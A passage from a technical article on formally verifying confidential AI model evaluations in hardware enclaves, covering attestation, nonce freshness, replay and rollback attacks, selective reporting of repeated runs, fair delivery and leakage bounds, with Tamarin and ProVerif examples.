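DevSend(W, h1, m, pk1, nD, nE) @ i
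   ==> (Ex id #e #b. Endorse('O', id) @ e  &  BootOn(id, 'mOK', pk1) @ b)
     | (Ex id #e #x. Endorse('O', id) @ e  &  RevealChip(id) @ x)
     | (Ex #x. RevealRoot() @ x)
     | (Ex #x. RevealParty('O') @ x)
```

If the developer has sent W, then W went to trusted software on a chip that O had certified. Under the second line, a stolen chip key can void this guarantee only if O had certified that chip, so a compromised server elsewhere no longer voids it. A modeller who trusts O's guards can also remove the rule that lets the attacker physically extract an enclave's key on O's machines. The rule for keys that leak through software should stay.

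Somebody still has to supply the correct identifiers. Sardar observes that public cloud customers depend on the provider for the machine's identifier and have no other source for its location. Sardar and colleagues similarly criticise an optional fix in Contrast, whose users must trust Edgeless Systems for the list of hardware identifiers. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which *TEE Anchor* discusses, instead has several organisations keep a shared public register of chips and their locations. Its members may have to see a machine in person before adding it, which makes the register harder to falsify but much more expensive to maintain.

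In a two-party evaluation, the choice of O matters more than the method. If the developer runs the machine, as Google did in the 2026 pilot, the machine claim does not reassure the evaluator. Both parties can rely on the claim if O is a data centre that neither controls.

A different kind of machine claim requires two components to be on the same machine, wherever that is. *PRA-TLS* uses this kind of claim for an enclave and a separate program that attests the application calling the enclave. Two enclaves can derive the same secret key only if they run on the same machine and carry the same developer's signature, so a report relayed from another computer fails the check. Model evaluations raise the same issue because the main processor and the graphics processor attest separately, and two valid reports do not by themselves prove that the chips are in the same server.

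## Freshness, replay and repeated runs

An evaluator who asks for a fresh result may want any of four guarantees:

- a fresh report: the hardware signed the attestation report after the evaluator picked its nonce
- a fresh result: the enclave computed r during the session in which the evaluator accepts it
- single use: every result the evaluator accepts comes from its own run, so no run counts twice
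- a recent run: the run took place within a stated time, such as the past week

Tamarin and ProVerif can check the claims about the report, the result and single use, because these concern only the order and number of events. They can't check the claim about "the past week" because neither tool has a clock.

### Three trace claims

The claims need one more event. `Start(A, n)` records that party A has picked the nonce n and begun a session. Without their honesty conditions, the evaluator's claims are:

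```
fresh report
  EvalSend(T, s, hH, m, pk1, nD, nE) @ i
    ==> Ex #a #j. Start('E', nE) @ a
                & Report('mOK', pk1, nD, nE) @ j  &  a < j  &  j < i

fresh result
  Accept('E', m, pk1, w, hH, c, nD, nE, r) @ i
    ==> Ex W H T s #a #j. Start('E', nE) @ a
                & Run('mOK', pk1, W, H, T, s, nD, nE, r) @ j
                & a < j  &  j < i

single use
  Accept('E', m, pk1, w, hH, c, nD, nE, r) @ i
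    & Accept('E', m, pk1, w, hH, c, nD, nE, r) @ i2   ==>   #i = #i2
```

The lemma `integrity_E` requires a matching run before each acceptance, but that run could be a year old. The fresh-result claim adds the condition `a < j`, which requires the run to come after the evaluator's session starts. The freshness claims allow a stale report if the vendor's key has been stolen, and a stale result if either that key or this enclave's key has been stolen. The single-use claim has no exceptions because it depends only on the evaluator's own bookkeeping. Even a thief with every key cannot make the evaluator accept twice in a session that it has closed.

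A protocol can guarantee that an attestation report is fresh without guaranteeing that the evaluation result is. Suppose an enclave stays up for a month and signs the results of many runs with one key and no nonces, while the evaluator reuses the same test items and salt. On Friday the evaluator sends a nonce and gets a new attestation report for that key. The attacker can then deliver Monday's result, and its signature will still verify under the attested key.

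Single use can also fail alone. For example, an evaluator might want the average of five runs, but their software crashes after accepting a result, restarts, finds the same message and counts it again. The run took place in that session, but its result has double weight in the average.

Agreement alone does not rule out replay. Wilson and colleagues point out that a Tamarin analysis of a TLS 1.3 draft proved only that the two sides agreed on their data. The analysis therefore did not establish that TLS resists replay, but this does not mean that a replay attack exists.

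ProVerif's `inj-event` keyword expresses single use. *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (Moustafa, Niemi and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a small device, such as an electronic key tag, that checks a phone before handing over a door key. The tag picks a nonce, and a verification server returns its verdict on the phone with that nonce. ProVerif proved that each acceptance by the tag has a separate start, measurement of the phone and verdict.

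### Two parties accept one result

The single-use claim names `'E'` in both of its lines because every successful run contains two acceptances of the same signed message:

```
Run(..., r) @ 1      Accept('D', ..., r) @ 2      Accept('E', ..., r) @ 3
```

If the claim ignored the party's name, the evaluator's acceptance would count as a replay of the developer's. The other remedy is to put role tags inside the data, as the Tamarin Prover manual does. The evaluator would accept `<'Enclave', 'E', t>` and the developer `<'Enclave', 'D', t>`, where t is the signed tuple. The enclave's final step would record one event for each tag.

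Naming the party in both lines works as well as a role tag when the model has only one evaluator. With several evaluators, a role tag also forbids a second evaluator from accepting the first one's run, which a claim that only compares names would allow.

### When a nonce guarantees both single use and a fresh result

Wilson and colleagues give a short proof that, in a protocol with injective agreement, an unpredictable nonce ensures that the partner's run happens after the party starts its own session. They call injective agreement with this guarantee "recent injective agreement". For the evaluator, the proof goes as follows.

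1. The evaluator accepts a result containing nE. By agreement, some `Run` event contains nE too.
2. The evaluator picked nE in its `Start` event, and no event before `Start` contains it.
3. The run therefore came after the start.

The argument fails if the enclave's signature does not cover nE, because step 1 depends on this. It also requires nE to be unique, to ensure single use, and unpredictable, to prevent a preplay attack, in which the attacker obtains the enclave's answer before the evaluator asks for it.

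| Value that marks the session | Single use | Fresh result |
|---|---|---|
| Random nonce that the evaluator picks | Holds | Holds |
| Counter that the evaluator increases by one each time | Holds | Fails, because the attacker can guess the next value |
| Random number that a public service announces each day | Fails | Holds to within a day |
| Random number that the enclave picks | Holds only if the evaluator keeps every old value | Fails |

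The last row describes a mistake that designers make. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) criticises a published standard for stating that the nonce "usually" comes from outside the attested device. A device that picks its own nonce can prepare a report in advance and present it after its state has changed. The nonce should always come from outside the device, for example from the party that relies on the answer.

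Even a good nonce shows only that the signature is recent. In the reference protocol, the enclave makes its key k and the hardware takes the measurement m at boot, before any nonce arrives. An operator could boot the trusted software, then hold back the nonces for a month while attacking the enclave's memory. When the nonces arrive, the hardware signs a fresh report about a month-old measurement and key, and all three claims still hold. The proof by Wilson and colleagues does not cover this case because its guarantees apply only to what happens after the party's start.

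The enclave could instead generate k after both nonces have arrived, which in Tamarin means creating `~k` in the reporting rule. The key would then be newer than both nonces, but the software that generates it could still have been running for a month.

### Whose nonce the signatures must cover

A session needs both nonces, nD and nE, even though the developer and the evaluator share it. If the attestation report and the signed result both include nE but omit nD, a dishonest evaluator can deceive the developer.

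1. In March the enclave tests the developer's model and signs a score of 62%. The evaluator keeps the report and the signed result.
2. The developer complains that the answer key contains mistakes. The evaluator promises to correct them and repeat the run with the same weights and harness.
3. In April the evaluator sends March's report. The vendor's signature and the measurement are correct, so the developer sends W.
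4. The evaluator sends March's result. The developer recomputes h(W) and h(H), and both match. It cannot check the commitment, and nE is a number that it never chose.

The developer accepts 62% as the score on the corrected test, although no enclave ran anything in April. The developer could detect the copy by comparing it with March's messages, but the guarantee would then depend on the developer's archive rather than on the protocol. The stale report can also harm secrecy. If the developer had sent newer weights in April, anyone who had stolen March's enclave key could have read them.

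An evaluator without nE in the signatures is in a better position because of its salt. It recomputes com(T,s) for every result, so a new s in each run works like a nonce, and an old result fails the comparison. But the evaluator sends s with T only after accepting the report, so the salt can't show that the report is fresh, and the evaluator may encrypt T to an old, stolen key. An evaluator that reuses one salt, so that readers can see that two models took the same test, also loses the protection against old results. The developer could get the same protection for its results by replacing h(W) with a commitment that uses a new salt in each run.

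In the reference protocol, the signed report and the signed result each contain both nonces. Including them only in the report would be enough for the two parties, because the enclave reports once and runs once per boot. The enclave signs the result with the key named in the report, so the run must come after the report and therefore after the nonces. An enclave that performs several runs under one key must also include the nonces in each result.

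The published listings of *Attestable Audits* contain no nonce from either party. Schnabl and colleagues state that they left out replay prevention and that real implementations need it. The first attestation covers only the enclave's public key, so a developer or auditor could not tell a current enclave from one that ran last year. An implementer has to put the same nonces in both this attestation and the separate one that the hardware signs for the audit, because the second does not include the public key and nothing else would connect it to the first.

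### Nonces, timestamps and epoch markers

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) is the standard description of how devices prove their state to each other. It covers three ways to establish freshness.

With a timestamp, the attested machine signs the current time. The reader subtracts that time from the time on its own clock and accepts the report if the difference is below a threshold, which must allow for disagreement between the clocks. This requires no extra message, but both clocks must be secure and roughly synchronised.

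A nonce adds a round trip, and the party that picks it has to remember it for a while, but that party needs no clock other than its own. If the evaluator picks nE at 10:00 and accepts the result at noon, the fresh-result claim implies that the run took place within those two hours. If a party limits how long each session can last, a fresh result therefore implies a recent run. Moustafa and colleagues also suggest such a timeout.

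An epoch marker is a value that a central service sends to everyone at intervals. A message that contains the latest marker must be newer than that marker. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes several formats, partly for large services in which remembering a nonce for every session is a burden. Many sessions can use the same marker, so it does not distinguish one run from another. With formats based on lists or counters, a receiver can detect replays, but only if it remembers which values it has already accepted.

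The IETF document also describes attacks on the markers. An attacker who can alter them can hold everyone in one epoch, and an attacker who drops them can keep a victim in an earlier epoch. Authenticating messages and detecting missing ones prevents both attacks. An attacker can still delay messages, which can lead a verifier to accept an old report as fresh after the attacker has compromised the machine.

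| | Nonce | Timestamp | Epoch marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies it | The party that checks the result | The machine that signs | A central service |
| What it needs | An extra round trip and a record of open nonces | Secure, roughly synchronised clocks | A trusted service and a rule for late markers |
| Does it tell two runs apart? | Yes | Not reliably | No |
| What an attacker gains from delay | Nothing beyond the party's time limit | Nothing beyond the threshold | An old report may pass as fresh |

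Nonces are the best choice for a two-party evaluation. The extra round trip takes little time compared with uploading a model, and the parties don't have to trust a clock. If the enclave took the time from its host, the operator could choose the date on the report.

A result from three years ago still carries valid signatures, so a regulator needs another way to tell when the run took place. It cannot rely on the parties' nonces, because it did not pick them, or send a nonce of its own, because the enclave shut down after the run. But the enclave could include a public epoch marker in the signed result. The marker's release date is then the earliest possible date for the run, provided that nobody could have predicted or forged the marker before its release. If somebody also enters the result in a dated public log, the date of the entry is the latest possible date. The regulator needs to trust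 only the marker service and the log.

### The best of 27 runs

If a developer and an evaluator run the same test on the same model 27 times and publish the highest score, that score is misleading even though every report and result is fresh. Injective agreement also holds, because each acceptance matches its own run among the 27 in the trace.

If random sampling adds independent, normally distributed noise to each score, the highest of 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the model's true mean. Most of that gain comes from the first ten runs. The best of two runs averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of a hundred 2.5.

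The compressed Llama model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on the three CPU set-ups that Schnabl and colleagues tested. The standard deviation, about two percentage points, gives a rough idea of the noise. With that much noise, a model with a true mean of 51% would have a published score of about 55% if only the best of 27 runs were published. The effect on a pass mark is larger, since a model with a 2.3% chance of passing in one run has a 46% chance of passing at least once in 27.

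The number 27 comes from a real case that Trask and colleagues cite. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that one frontier lab tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the top scorer. The variants were different models, not repeated runs of one model, so some of the winner's lead may have been real. Its score was still biased upwards, because choosing the highest score favours lucky models as well as good ones.

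The developer cannot repeat a run alone, because the evaluator has to send T each time. An evaluator that the developer pays may be willing to resend it. If the developer hosts the enclave, it can also trick an honest evaluator into resending T. The host can switch the enclave off, which Trask and colleagues describe as the host's one special privilege. In the reference protocol, r travels unencrypted, so the developer can also see a bad score, block the evaluator's copy, blame a crash and ask for another run.

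Encrypting r to the evaluator removes this option, because the developer no longer knows which runs to spoil. AVERI's run in the 2026 pilot had this protection, since only AVERI could decrypt the model's outputs. An evaluator who wants a low score and hosts the machine could still select runs in the same way.

### Limiting or recording the runs

Ruling out selection requires a further claim. One version allows at most one run for each pair of model and test:

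```
Run('mOK', pk1, W, H1, T, s1, nD1, nE1, r1) @ i
  & Run('mOK', pk2, W, H2, T, s2, nD2, nE2, r2) @ j   ==>   #i = #j
```

Two runs can count as repeats even if their salts differ, because the enclave sees T itself. If it counted commitments instead, the evaluator could pick a new salt and run the test again. Runs with different harnesses can also count as repeats, because the parties could otherwise change a random seed in H and try again.

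This rule is strict but easy to evade, because a developer who changes one unimportant bit of W formally has a new model. The rule also lets the host ruin an evaluation by switching the enclave off partway through the only permitted run.

The other version of the claim allows repeated runs but requires a public record of each one:

```
Run('mOK', pk1, W, H, T, s, nD, nE, r) @ i
   ==>  Ex #j.  Logged(h(W), com(T,s), nD, nE) @ j  &  j < i
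```

`Logged` means that a public log has added an entry for the run. The condition `j < i` is essential because, if the enclave logged the run only after computing r, the host could let good scores through to the log and block the rest. The enclave should therefore not start the run until it has a signed receipt from the log. A reader who finds 27 entries and one published score will then know to ask about the other 26 runs. The honesty condition has to list the log's key. The evaluator has to use the same salt for every run of a test, or 27 runs of one test will look like runs of 27 different tests. If each entry also names the developer, the log will show when one developer has tested a series of slightly different models, which the one-run rule would miss.

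In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave publishes to a public log only after the audit. Blocking an unwelcome log entry is a denial-of-service attack, a type of attack that Schnabl and colleagues exclude from their threat model.

A third approach is to make repeated runs useless. The enclave could derive the random seed from h(W) and h(T), so a second run with the same harness would give the same score. This needs no record of earlier runs, but it works only if the computation is exactly repeatable, which a fixed seed alone does not guarantee.

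### Restoring an old state

Nonces work within one session, but a limit on runs must hold across enclaves that may boot months apart. A new enclave has only the data it has received since boot. Schnabl and colleagues deliberately start each user's session with wiped memory and no persistent storage, so that no trace of anyone's prompts remains. An enclave built that way has no record of earlier runs, so the count must be stored outside it.

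The obvious place is a file on the host's disk, which the enclave encrypts with a key available only to enclaves with the same measurement. The host cannot read or alter this file, but it can restore an old copy:

1. The enclave reads the file, which records no earlier run. It runs the test, gets 49% and saves a new file that records one run.
2. The host replaces the new file with the old one.
3. Another enclave with the same measurement decrypts the file, finds no earlier run and runs the test again.

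This is a rollback attack, a replay against the enclave. The file is genuine but stale, so the enclave, like the human parties, has to use a nonce to check freshness. It sends the nonce to something outside the host's control that holds the current count, such as the public log, the evaluator's server or a hardware counter that can only increase.

A host that could restore the memory of a running enclave would be harder to stop. Schnabl and colleagues include such rollbacks in their threat model, but rely on isolation and memory encryption against physical attackers. Encryption hides the memory's contents but does not by itself prevent someone from restoring an old encrypted copy. Suppose the host takes a snapshot just after W and T arrive, lets the enclave finish, then restores the snapshot. The enclave draws new random numbers and signs a second result with the same key and the same nonces.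 The host can then deliver whichever score it prefers. Neither party receives a second request, and the evaluator's three freshness claims all still hold. A log receipt doesn't help if the snapshot already contains it. It would help if the enclave had fixed its random seed before the snapshot, because the second run would then repeat the first.

A Tamarin model can miss all of this. If a fact such as `Unused(W, T)` represents the right to one run, the enclave's rule uses it up and nothing brings it back, so the model assumes that rollback is impossible. The modeller has to add the attack as a rule, in the same way as a stolen key:

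```
rule Rollback:
  [ Done(W, T) ] --[ Rollback(W, T) ]-> [ Unused(W, T) ]
```

The one-run claim then holds only with `Rollback(W, T)` among its exceptions. Another mistake is to apply the Tamarin Prover manual's restriction `unique` to the pair (W, T) in the enclave's run. This restriction discards every trace in which a chosen event occurs twice with the same value, so using it here assumes the one-run claim instead of proving it.

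ProVerif errs in the opposite direction. Kremer and Künnemann (2014) explain in *Automated analysis of security protocols with global state* that its usual encoding of a memory cell lets a read return any value the protocol ever writes there, including one it writes later. This produces false attacks for a reliable hardware counter, but an enclave reading a file on the host's disk should expect to get old values. Cremers, Jacomme and Lukert report in *Subterm-based proof techniques* that both tools have since gained better support for counters. They extended Tamarin to use the fact that a value only ever grows, which is valid only if the real counter cannot go backwards.

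## Which goals a symbolic verifier can express

A symbolic verifier can check most goals of a confidential evaluation directly, but some need added assumptions and others cannot be stated symbolically. The table sorts the goals by what a verifier must examine to check them.

| What the check needs | Goal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | Secrecy of W in full, or of a named part or copy | A single run in which the attacker derives the term refutes it |
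| One trace | The enclave runs only the approved harness | Two events must contain the same hash |
| One trace | Result integrity, and binding to weights, harness and test | Each acceptance needs a run with matching values |
| One trace | Credit and responsibility for a score | The same, in a model with at least two developers |
| One trace | Attestation tied to the connection and the machine | Events record the keys and chip identifiers |
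| One trace | Fresh report, fresh result, single use | Only the order and number of events matter |
| One trace | At most one run, or a log entry for each run | The same, if the model includes rollback |
| One trace | An honest run can finish | One complete run proves it |
| Two systems | Strong secrecy of T | The attacker must not be able to tell T1 from T2 |
| Two systems | Resistance to guessing T | The attacker must not be able to tell a right guess from a wrong one |
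| Two systems | Secrecy of T among tests with equal results | The same comparison as strong secrecy, with r held fixed |
| Two systems | Hiding whether two runs used the same test | One test used twice must look like two tests |
| Added assumptions | Fair delivery of r | Honest parties must keep going and some messages must arrive |
| Added assumptions | A run within the past week | Events need timestamps |
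| Added assumptions | Secrecy despite known leaks of length or timing | The modeller has to add each leak by hand |
| No symbolic statement | A limit on how many bits r reveals | Terms have no probabilities |
| No symbolic statement | Numerical correctness of r | `eval` is a symbol and performs no arithmetic |
| No symbolic statement | Absence of unknown side channels | The model contains only the leaks that somebody put in |
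| No symbolic statement | Validity of the harness | It depends on facts outside the protocol |

### How much a result reveals

None of the secrecy claims for T, including the repair that compares only test sets with equal results, measures how much r reveals. Counting the possible values of r gives a rough measure. If r has N possible values, it can reveal at most log2(N) bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The table below gives the limits for a test of 500 items. Its last row assumes a model that picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 2^17.

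| What the enclave releases | Possible results | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Score rounded to a whole percentage | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Number of correct answers | 501 | 9.0 bits |
| A mark for each item | 2^500 | 500 bits |
| Answers of 200 tokens each | 2^1,700,000 | 1.7 million bits |

These limits apply both to what the developer learns about T and to what the evaluator learns about W. The actual leak is smaller when the party receiving the result can partly predict it. If the developer expects its model to get each item right with probability one half, independently of the others, it learns about 5.5 bits from the number of correct answers. If it expects 90% accuracy, still independently across items, it learns about 234 bits from a full list of marks instead of 500.

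Leakage adds up over repeated runs, so 27 scores can reveal up to 242 bits. Limiting the number of bits also does not control which bits leak. One bit is enough to show whether a test covers a particular pathogen, and a dishonest developer can choose which fact leaks by submitting a model built to reveal it.

Full answers create a further risk for W, called model extraction, in which a thief trains a second model to imitate the answers. `secrecy_W` still holds after this succeeds, because the thief never derives W. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per weight takes up 128 billion bits, so 1.7 million bits of answers cannot determine its weights. Five hundred answers are few for model extraction, but an evaluator who runs many tests collects more.

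*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) also treats extraction as a separate problem. The system runs a company's model in an enclave on the customer's machine. Its definition of model secrecy requires that the customer could reproduce everything it sees using only an ordinary query interface on the company's server. Any attack on the enclave would then also work on the server. Extraction needs only queries, so the definition permits it, and the system adds a separate defence against it inside the enclave.

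### Correct arithmetic and a meaningful test

If the enclave's software multiplies matrices incorrectly, `integrity_E` still holds, because in the model the wrong answer is also called `eval(W, H, T)`.

A symbolic model can treat two numerical results as the same term or as different terms, but it cannot express that they are close enough. This matters because even correct software can produce slightly different numbers. *CRYPTFLOW* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) converts models from floating-point to whole-number arithmetic, which is much faster for cryptographic methods that compute on secret data. In its example, 400.1 × 0.3 + 200.1 × 0.1 is exactly 140.04, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 140.040009 and the converted program gives about 140.04000002.

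In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, converted image classifiers were as accurate as the originals, whereas earlier conversions by hand had lost significant accuracy. An evaluation enclave that uses ordinary graphics-processor arithmetic avoids this conversion, but the same kind of test is still needed if the model is compressed or a numerical library is faulty.

The validity of the harness is a claim about the world outside the enclave. For example, a regulator may want to know that a model with a low score on a biosecurity test would be little help to somebody making a pathogen. A modeller could add an event `Dangerous(W)` and claim that it never occurs for a model with a low score, but whoever writes the rule that determines when the event occurs must assume the answer. Better evidence would come from trials that compare what people achieve with and without the model.

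### Clock time

To give events clock times, Barthe, Dal Lago and colleagues (2022), in *Tidy*, extended the applied pi calculus, which ProVerif uses, with timestamps and conditions on them. In that style, the evaluator's side of a session might look like this:

```
out(nE)@t0;
in(result)@t2 when t2 < t0 + week;
event Accept(...)
```

The evaluator sends its nonce at time t0 and accepts a result only if it arrives within a week. Together with the fresh-result claim, this limit ensures that the run was recent.

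Barthe and colleagues needed to model durations to analyze timed commitments, which hide a value for a set time d, after which anyone can force them open. A protocol that uses a timed commitment is safe only if the other party has to reply before d has passed. Without durations, a tool cannot distinguish a safe deadline from an unsafe one. They found a way to check timed safety claims using Tamarin as the underlying prover, so Tamarin can check a claim about "the past week" once somebody has translated it.

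### Timing, length and hardware leaks

Symbolic models omit side channels, and so do some hardware makers' guarantees. *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, by Pass, Shi and Tramèr, describes the attacker that Intel's older SGX enclaves were meant to resist. That attacker can tap the memory but cannot observe the addresses on the memory bus or measure timing or power consumption.

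Timing could matter a good deal in an evaluation. Language models produce answers one token at a time, so an operator who can time each item can estimate the length of its answer. Because refusals are often short, the operator may learn which items the model refused, even if the enclave releases only a total.

As with `size(W)`, a modeller can add this leak by making the enclave's rule output `len(answer)` in the clear, but this works only for leaks somebody has already thought of.

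Other methods address the problem closer to the hardware. Hanzlik and colleagues note that a programmer can avoid many software side channels by writing code whose memory accesses and branches do not depend on secret data. But such code is not enough to stop an attack they cite, which broke a whole generation of SGX. *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) gives machine-checked proofs about an abstract enclave platform. Such proofs support the assumption that enclaves boot and report as the protocol model describes, but only against the attackers specified in the proofs.

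Pass and colleagues also consider a "transparent" enclave, whose contents may leak through side channels although its hardware signatures remain sound. If the reference protocol ran on such hardware, the attacker would learn W, T and k. Integrity would fail along with secrecy because k signs the result. If the hardware signed the result directly with kV, W and T would still leak, but the parties could trust the score. A modeller can test this variant by giving the attacker everything inside the enclave while keeping kV secret.

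### Fair delivery

Fair delivery requires that either both parties can get the result r or neither can. A developer that hosts the enclave could violate this by seeing a score of 49% and switching the machine off before the evaluator's copy is sent.

A dishonest developer need not record an `Accept` event, so the evaluator's claim has to refer to what the attacker knows:

```
Run(m, pk1, W, H, T, s, nD, nE, r) @ i  &  K(r) @ j
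   ==>  Ex #k. Accept('E', m, pk1, h(W), h(H), com(T,s), nD, nE, r) @ k
```

One goal is that if the enclave has computed r and the attacker knows r, the evaluator accepts r at some point, possibly later. This is a liveness goal because it requires something to happen eventually. The other trace claims are safety goals, which a finite trace can violate in a way that no continuation can undo. If a finite trace ends before the evaluator accepts r, a continuation could still satisfy the liveness goal.

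Tamarin normally counts unfinished executions as traces, so the formula fails for any protocol in which the attacker can learn r before the evaluator accepts it, even if the evaluator's copy would have arrived a moment later. A protocol can satisfy the formula by delivering r secretly to the evaluator first and releasing it to the developer only after receiving a signed receipt. But the developer's version of the claim then fails, because one party has to receive r first and the evaluator can withhold the receipt.

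To state the goal for both parties, the modeller has to rule out executions that stop for no reason. Tamarin Prover's *Model Specification using Processes* describes an option called `translation-progress`, which keeps only the traces in which every process has gone as far as it can. A process may stop only if it has finished, is waiting for input or is a replicated process that could start again. The option also makes it possible to model a time-out:

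```
(in(result); event Accept('E', ...)) + (out('help'); 0)
```

The `+` denotes a choice. If no result arrives, the evaluator must eventually take the second branch and ask for help.

Progress alone does not ensure that messages arrive, because the attacker can still block a request for help. Recovery protocols therefore often rely on a trusted third party that the other parties can reach over a reliable channel, which the attacker cannot block. Tamarin's process language has a built-in theory for such channels.

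Backes, Dreier and colleagues (2017), in *A Novel Approach for Reasoning about Liveness in Cryptographic Protocols*, developed this method and applied it to ASW and GJM, two well-known fair exchange protocols. They found the known attacks and also new ones, which earlier analyses had missed because they covered only a limited number of sessions. They then proved fairness and timeliness for corrected versions of the protocols, with any number of sessions.

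To apply the method to an evaluation, the modeller has to give the enclave an extra branch that lets it stop at any point, and apply the progress assumption only to the honest parties and the third party. If the enclave were an ordinary process, the progress option would force it to send r, and the model would leave out the case where someone switches it off.

With that branch in the model, the reference protocol fails the claim, but a modified version can satisfy it. In the modified version, the enclave encrypts the signed result to a third party, such as the operator of a public log, which decrypts it and sends it to both parties over reliable channels. If the host switches the enclave off early or blocks the ciphertext, neither party gets r, which is fair. The host cannot read the ciphertext, so it cannot suppress only the bad scores. Both parties have to trust the third party to forward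 the result, and the third party learns r.

*Fair Marketplace for Secure Outsourced Computations* (2018) makes a similar tradeoff for paid computation. Its enclave encrypts the output under a key that combines a value from the client with one from the machine's operator. According to the paper, this makes the output less available but keeps the exchange of output for payment fair. A timed commitment would not be enough in an evaluation, because the host could block the evaluator's copy of the commitment.

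In the model used by Pass and colleagues, two parties can fairly compute arbitrary functions if both have secure processors with trusted clocks, but not if only one party has such a processor. Some tasks, such as a fair coin flip, need only one, so the result does not rule out fairly computing a simple score with one processor. But a designer who wants to guarantee fairness for any harness needs either a second such processor or a third party.

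### A precedent from electronic voting

Some goals concern the whole result and do not look like a correspondence between events. In voting, end-to-end verifiability requires the published result to consist of exactly the votes of all honest voters who check their ballots, those of some honest voters who do not, and at most one vote per dishonest voter. Existing tools cannot check this directly, because that requires comparing whole collections of votes.

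Earlier analyses split the goal into smaller properties, such as "the counted ballot is the one the voter cast". These properties were sufficient but not necessary, so a sound voting system could fail them. Cheval, Cortier and Debant (2023), in *Election Verifiability with ProVerif*, proved that a system has end-to-end verifiability if and only if it satisfies two queries. With longer event names, they are:

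```
Finish & inj-Counted(x)
   ==>  inj-Checks(z) & Verified(z, x)
     |  inj-DoesNotCheck(z) & Voted(z, x)
     |  inj-Corrupt(z)

Finish & inj-Verified(z, x)  ==>  inj-Counted(x)
```

In these queries, z is a voter, x is a vote, and `inj-` marks events that must match one to one. The first query requires each counted vote to belong to a different voter. The second requires every vote that an honest voter has verified to be counted. `Finish` means that the count is complete, so neither query requires a count to finish, and neither is a liveness goal. Cheval and colleagues applied the method to four voting protocols, including Helios and Swiss Post.

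An evaluation has a similar goal, which is that the score covers every item in T exactly once. Let `InTest` record each item that the enclave receives and `Counted` each item that goes into the score:

```
Finish(pk1) & inj-Counted(pk1, x)  ==>  inj-InTest(pk1, x)
Finish(pk1) & inj-InTest(pk1, x)   ==>  inj-Counted(pk1, x)
```

In each finished run, the enclave counts each item at most as often as it appears in T (the first query) and at least as often (the second), so the collection of counted items equals T. The harness by Schnabl and colleagues skips prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, so it would violate the second query if T contained one. `binding` would still hold, because the skipping is part of H.

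To use these queries, the modeller has to replace the single symbol `eval` with a process that handles one item at a time. That makes the proof harder, and the queries still don't check whether the marks are right.

### Expressible but not provable

A tool may be unable to prove a goal even if the goal can be written as a formula. *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (Cortier and Kremer, 2017) gives an algorithm that decides whether an attacker can derive a secret from a fixed list of messages. The problem is undecidable when the number of sessions is unlimited. Verification in the timed language of Barthe and colleagues is undecidable even for a fixed number of sessions.

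Whether a tool finds a proof, and in how many steps, may depend on the order in which it tackles subproblems. Tamarin Prover's *Advanced Features* gives an example in which a protocol must never accept the same pair of values twice. One value has a simple origin and the other a complicated one. Tamarin proves the claim in 10 steps if the user supplies a small program that makes it work on the simple value first. One of the built-in orderings takes 162 steps, and the default ordering never finishes. So if Tamarin runs all night on `integrity_E` without an answer, that is not evidence of an attack.

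ProVerif more often finishes with an inconclusive answer. Its translation discards details such as how many times a process has performed a step. Its analysis may therefore include an attack in which one enclave, with one key, takes in two different sets of inputs, even though the process reads its inputs only once. If this impossible attack breaks the claim, ProVerif can report only that it found no proof. Its same-branch rule can also prevent it from proving a true equivalence.

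When one tool fails, a modeller can sometimes get an answer from another. SAPIC+, the process language built into Tamarin, can export a model to ProVerif or to DeepSec, a tool that decides equivalence for a fixed number of sessions. According to Tamarin Prover, researchers have proved the translation correct, and a lemma proved in one tool can serve as an assumption in another. For example, DeepSec could settle a secrecy claim for T that is too strict for ProVerif, but only for an evaluator who runs a few sessions.

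### One ideal functionality

A list of separate claims can omit a goal that nobody thought of. The rival approach describes the evaluation as it would run if the parties had an incorruptible helper, called an ideal functionality:

```
F_eval:   receive W and an approval of H from D
          receive T and an approval of H from E
          return r = eval(W, H, T) to D and E
```

The security claim is that the real protocol is as good as this helper. Künnemann, Patrignani and Cecchetti (2024), in *Computationally Bounded Robust Compilation and Universally Composable Security*, give the standard definition:

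```
for every attacker A there is a simulator S such that, for every environment Z,
    EXEC(Z, A, protocol)  ≈  EXEC(Z, S, F_eval)
```

The environment Z chooses the parties' inputs, sees their outputs and guesses whether it is interacting with the real protocol or the helper. The simulator S must imitate the attack using only what the helper reveals. If S succeeds, the attack on the real protocol revealed nothing more. The sign `≈` means that Z's chance of telling the two apart shrinks very quickly as keys get longer.

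This one claim covers secrecy of W and T, correctness of r and agreement on H. It also covers leaks that `secrecy_W` misses, such as half of the weights or a compressed copy, because a simulator without W could not produce them. The helper's description must include every permitted leak. For the reference protocol, `F_eval` would have to give the attacker r, `h(W)`, `h(H)` and the message lengths. It need not reveal anything for `com(T,s)`, since the simulator can commit to a dummy value as long as nobody opens the commitment. The definition carries over to larger systems that use the protocol, so a designer can analyse them with `F_eval` in its place.

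The approach still does not limit what r reveals or make the harness valid. It also handles stolen keys less flexibly than a symbolic verifier, where separate lemmas can show which goals still hold after a given key is stolen. Pass and colleagues model all secure processors in the world as one functionality, G_att. A party can install a program in an enclave and run it on inputs. G_att keeps the program's memory secret and signs the program together with each output, using a manufacturer's key. The model assumes this key never leaks, so a theorem based on G_att does not cover its theft. The paper does not claim that any existing processor behaves like G_att.

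Tamarin's process language includes a smaller idealisation of the same kind. A process at a given location can produce `report(m)`, and others can check that the report came from that location. The modeller lists the locations for which the attacker can produce reports, instead of writing a rule that reveals the vendor's key.

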